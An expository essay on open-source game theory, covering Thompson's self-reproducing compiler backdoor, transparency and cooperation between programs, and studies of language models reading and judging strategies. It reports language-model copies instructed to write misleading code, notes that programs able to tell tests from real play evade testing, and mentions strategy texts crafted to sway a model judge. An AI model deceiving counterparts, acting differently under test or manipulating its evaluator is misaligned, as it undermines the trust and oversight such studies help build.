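Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how hard such a substitution can be to find. A machine usually doesn't run source code directly. A program called a compiler first translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions:

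1. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. When it compiles the compiler's own source code, it puts both additions into the new compiler.

Once this compiler exists, its author can delete the additions from the source code, and the altered compiler will put them back whenever it compiles the clean code. A reader could then read every line of source code for both the password program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Compiling the same code with an independently written compiler can expose the trick, but only if that compiler doesn't contain the same additions.

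### One program, many goals

Even complete and honest source code doesn't settle what an agent wants or believes. Suppose a program chooses between a bet that pays x dollars if it rains and one that pays y dollars if it stays dry, and it takes the first bet exactly when 4x is greater than y. Two agents that differ in what they want and believe could both choose this way.

| | Chance of rain | Value of a dollar in rain | Value of a dollar when dry | Takes the rain bet when |
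|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.8x > 0.2y |
| Second agent | 50% | 4 | 1 | 2x > 0.5y |

Both conditions amount to 4x > y, so the two agents agree about every pair of bets. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so a change in one can often offset a change in the other without affecting any choice. One can also trivially assign goals to any program by saying that it values doing exactly what its code makes it do.

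Source code can contain more clues about an agent's goals than its policy does. If the code stores 0.8 under the name "chance of rain", the first description seems right. But the programmer could rename that variable, or store only the products of probability and value, without changing the program's behavior. MacAskill's calculator example concerns which function a machine computes, whereas here the goals are uncertain even though the function is known.

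A player who only has to respond to the program's move doesn't need to know the program's goals. The goals matter more when the owner may rewrite the program, because the two agents in the table would react differently to a weather forecast.

### A belief in place of the source code

Program games usually let each program read all of its opponent's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* also models cases where a program has less information about its opponent. Both players choose from the same finite set of programs, and each program receives a belief about its opponent in the form of a probability for every program in the set.

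The designer of the game chooses a rule, called a transparency map, that determines which belief the program receives for each program the opponent might submit. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

In this game, a program such as DupocBot needs a rule for acting on a belief. The paper gives each program a caution level α. The program works out what it would do against each possible opponent, adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α. Suppose DupocBot assigns a 70% probability to facing another DupocBot and 30% to facing a program that always defects. It cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8.

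This makes DupocBot exploitable, because it can still prove that another DupocBot would cooperate, but its opponent may be the program that always defects.

### When players can change their programs unnoticed

Whether partial transparency can support cooperation depends on what players can hide. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit, any belief it might receive and any move they would like to make, there is another program that

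- gives the opponent the same belief as the original program did;
- makes the desired move on receiving that belief about the opponent.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria, in which neither player chooses a program at random, have the same outcomes as in the original game.

Suppose first that two programs form an equilibrium, but player 1's move is not a best reply to player 2's. Player 1 can then switch to a program that makes a better move and looks the same to player 2. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move. Since player 2's program hasn't changed, player 1's new program receives the same belief as the old one and makes the better move. Player 1 gains by switching, which can't happen in an equilibrium. The same argument applies to player 2, so each move must be a best reply to the other.

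For the other half, suppose two moves form an equilibrium of the original game, and each player submits a program that always makes their move. Neither program responds to its belief, so a player who switches programs can change only their own move, which brings no gain.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The same result applies if players can secretly run code other than the code they show. Each player can then make any move while showing the same text, so both have undetectable deviations, and Match and DupocBot no longer support cooperation.

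Testing a program without reading it can leave a similar gap. If the opponent sees only how the program behaves on certain test inputs, the program's owner can change what it does on all other inputs without the opponent noticing. Testing therefore deters defection only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

According to the theorem, cooperation is lost when every belief the opponent might receive is produced by at least as many programs as there are moves. With eight programs and two moves, this condition can hold only if there are at most four different beliefs. If there are more, the theorem doesn't apply, but cooperation may still fail for other reasons.

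### How much transparency cooperation needs

The same paper measured the effect of transparency with eight hand-written programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two each make a fixed move, and DupocBot and CupodBot search for proofs. The other four run the opponent against test programs. One of them, for example, copies the move the opponent makes against a program that always cooperates. The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector.

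The beliefs give higher probabilities to programs that resemble the actual opponent. One series of experiments measured resemblance by behaviour, counting how many of the eight programs two opponents treat differently. The other compared texts, counting the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's. If d is the distance between two programs, the belief weights each program in proportion to

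e^(−d/T),

where T is a setting that controls how blurred the belief is.

With the behavioural measure and T = 1, a program that faces DupocBot is given a belief that assigns about 67% to DupocBot, 9% to each of the three programs closest to it and small probabilities to the rest. The programs DupocBot would cooperate with, itself and two others, have a total probability of about 77%. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate if their caution level is 0.7, but defect if it is 0.8.

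To compare the two measures, the paper defines the transparency level t as the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a signal with t = 0.5 provides as much information, on average, as one and a half questions. The experiments used 101 transparency levels from 0 to 1 and nine caution levels. The researchers calculated the equilibria for each combination and also simulated populations in which successful programs spread.

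The table shows the lowest transparency level at which some equilibrium has both players always cooperating.

| Caution level α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs based on behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Beliefs based on text | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural beliefs and α = 0.8, for example, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome when the transparency level is 0.47. Raising the level by just 0.01 makes full cooperation stable, and all the simulated populations then end up cooperating. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium above the threshold, but no simulated population ends there.

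Below the thresholds, populations settle on mutual defection, with three small exceptions for behavioural beliefs. In those exceptions, four programs keep replacing one another, and both players cooperate only about 20% of the time.

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, because a blurred belief always assigns some probability to opponents they would defect against. At α = 1, any such probability makes them defect, so cooperation requires complete transparency.

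These thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs. In both series, the most likely program in the belief is always the one the opponent submitted, because its distance from itself is zero. A program that looked only at the most likely candidate would therefore identify its opponent at any transparency level above zero. The eight programs instead add up probabilities, which prevents cooperation below the threshold. The players have no undetectable deviations there, since each of the eight programs produces a different belief.

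These results, like those under full transparency, assume that there are no short proofs that certain searches fail. Under the opposite assumption, programs still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, then disappear and return as transparency increases. The paper leaves open whether more transparency helps in general.

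### How well language models read programs

DupocBot needs proofs, but a reader can also form an impression of what a program does, as people do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models do this. The models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public Python library, and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to find the correct answers.

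They tested 12 models on three versions of the code: the original, one with no comments and meaningless names for the strategies, and one in which a tool had replaced every name with a random-looking string. Most models answered once directly and once after writing out their reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini always reason before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

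| Model | Original, direct | Original, with reasoning | All names replaced, direct | All names replaced, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2 | 79.7 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4 | 75.1 | 43.6 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 72.2 | 81.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 77.2 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 82.6 | – | 83.4 |
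| o4-mini | – | 87.6 | – | 84.2 |

Reasoning helped every model tested with both methods, and the weakest models gained the most. Replacing the names lowered the best models' scores by only a few points, so they were relying on more than the names. But even o4-mini misjudged about 38 of the 239 strategies after the names were replaced. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, and always giving the more common answer would do at least as well.

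The models did worse on strategies that use random numbers, partly because the correct answer depends on luck. A strategy that defects 5% of the time still has a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten rounds. If a strategy is deterministic, running its code for ten rounds gives the answer with certainty, which makes running the code more reliable than reading it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the models' training data may have included writing about these well-known strategies. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

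The same study had two copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. In each round, the copies wrote new programs after seeing the code their opponent had used in the previous round. The programs could also read the opponent's current code while playing, but they did this much less after the first round. Another model classified the later programs and found that only 9.9% showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Most of the reading therefore happened before the copies wrote their programs.

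Some copies had instructions to deceive their opponents, for instance through the way their code looked. Only these copies often wrote misleading programs, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

### Strategies in plain language

In the game that Glass designed, each player's strategy is a short text in English rather than code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or takes everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played the dictator once against every strategy, including itself, for 81 decisions.

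A strategy called Mirror got the best score. It shares exactly when the recipient would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last.

Two other models judged the same pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The disagreements were about borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal. This consistency is impressive for texts with no exact rules, but it does not measure accuracy, because nobody can run a paragraph of English to get the right answer and all three models could make the same mistake.

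When Mirror meets a copy of itself, the text doesn't determine the outcome, because the rule is consistent with both copies sharing or both taking. A program that ran its opponent would never finish here, but the judge decided that the copies share. Glass thinks the author of such a strategy probably intended this. The decision therefore comes from the judge's understanding of people who write such rules, and another judge could read the rule correctly and decide differently.

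Reading another player's code correctly doesn't guarantee cooperation either. One strategy takes from anyone who would share with a player that always takes. Another treats each recipient as that recipient would treat a player that always shares. Both share with Mirror and with copies of themselves, but they take from each other because the first takes from players that always share, while the second shares with them.

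Glass also calculated which strategies different authors would choose. Some authors in the model cared only about their own payoff, some only about everyone's total, and some about both. They mostly chose the same three strategies, so a reader could learn very little about an author's goals from the text.

Plain language also makes it possible to manipulate the reader. Under an earlier announcement of the game, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a commenter predicted that the best strategy would be a text that makes language models favour it regardless of the opponent's text. The reply was that someone checks the entries by hand and rejects clear attempts. The commenter suggested using programs that examine each other instead, but the reply called this unworkable because any program complex enough to analyse others is itself too hard to analyse.

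### Writing agents that are easy to read

The theorems of Turing and Rice concern all possible programs, but an agent that benefits from being predicted can be designed to be easy to predict. It can be short, avoid loops and random numbers, and store nothing between runs. Its author can also publish a proof of what it does, which others can check quickly even though finding it may take a very long search.

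Agents often have good reasons to make their source code easy to understand. In the dictator game, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so a strategy that others mistake for a selfish one loses a lot. DupocBot creates a similar incentive by defecting against any program it can't read. CupodBot, by contrast, rewards defectors for writing obscure code.

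A program that always cooperates is as easy to read as any, but others can exploit it. To avoid exploitation, an agent has to respond to its opponent, so the opponent must be readable too. Match does this with two lines of code, but it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. More flexible programs are harder to read.

Even if an agent's source code is clear, reading it also doesn't prove that the agent is running it. To verify that, the players need a referee who runs the submitted code, or some other way to check what the machine is running.

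An agent that profits when others mispredict it has no reason to make its source code clear. Readers can therefore treat obscure code as a warning sign, but they will then also reject cooperative programs that are merely complicated.
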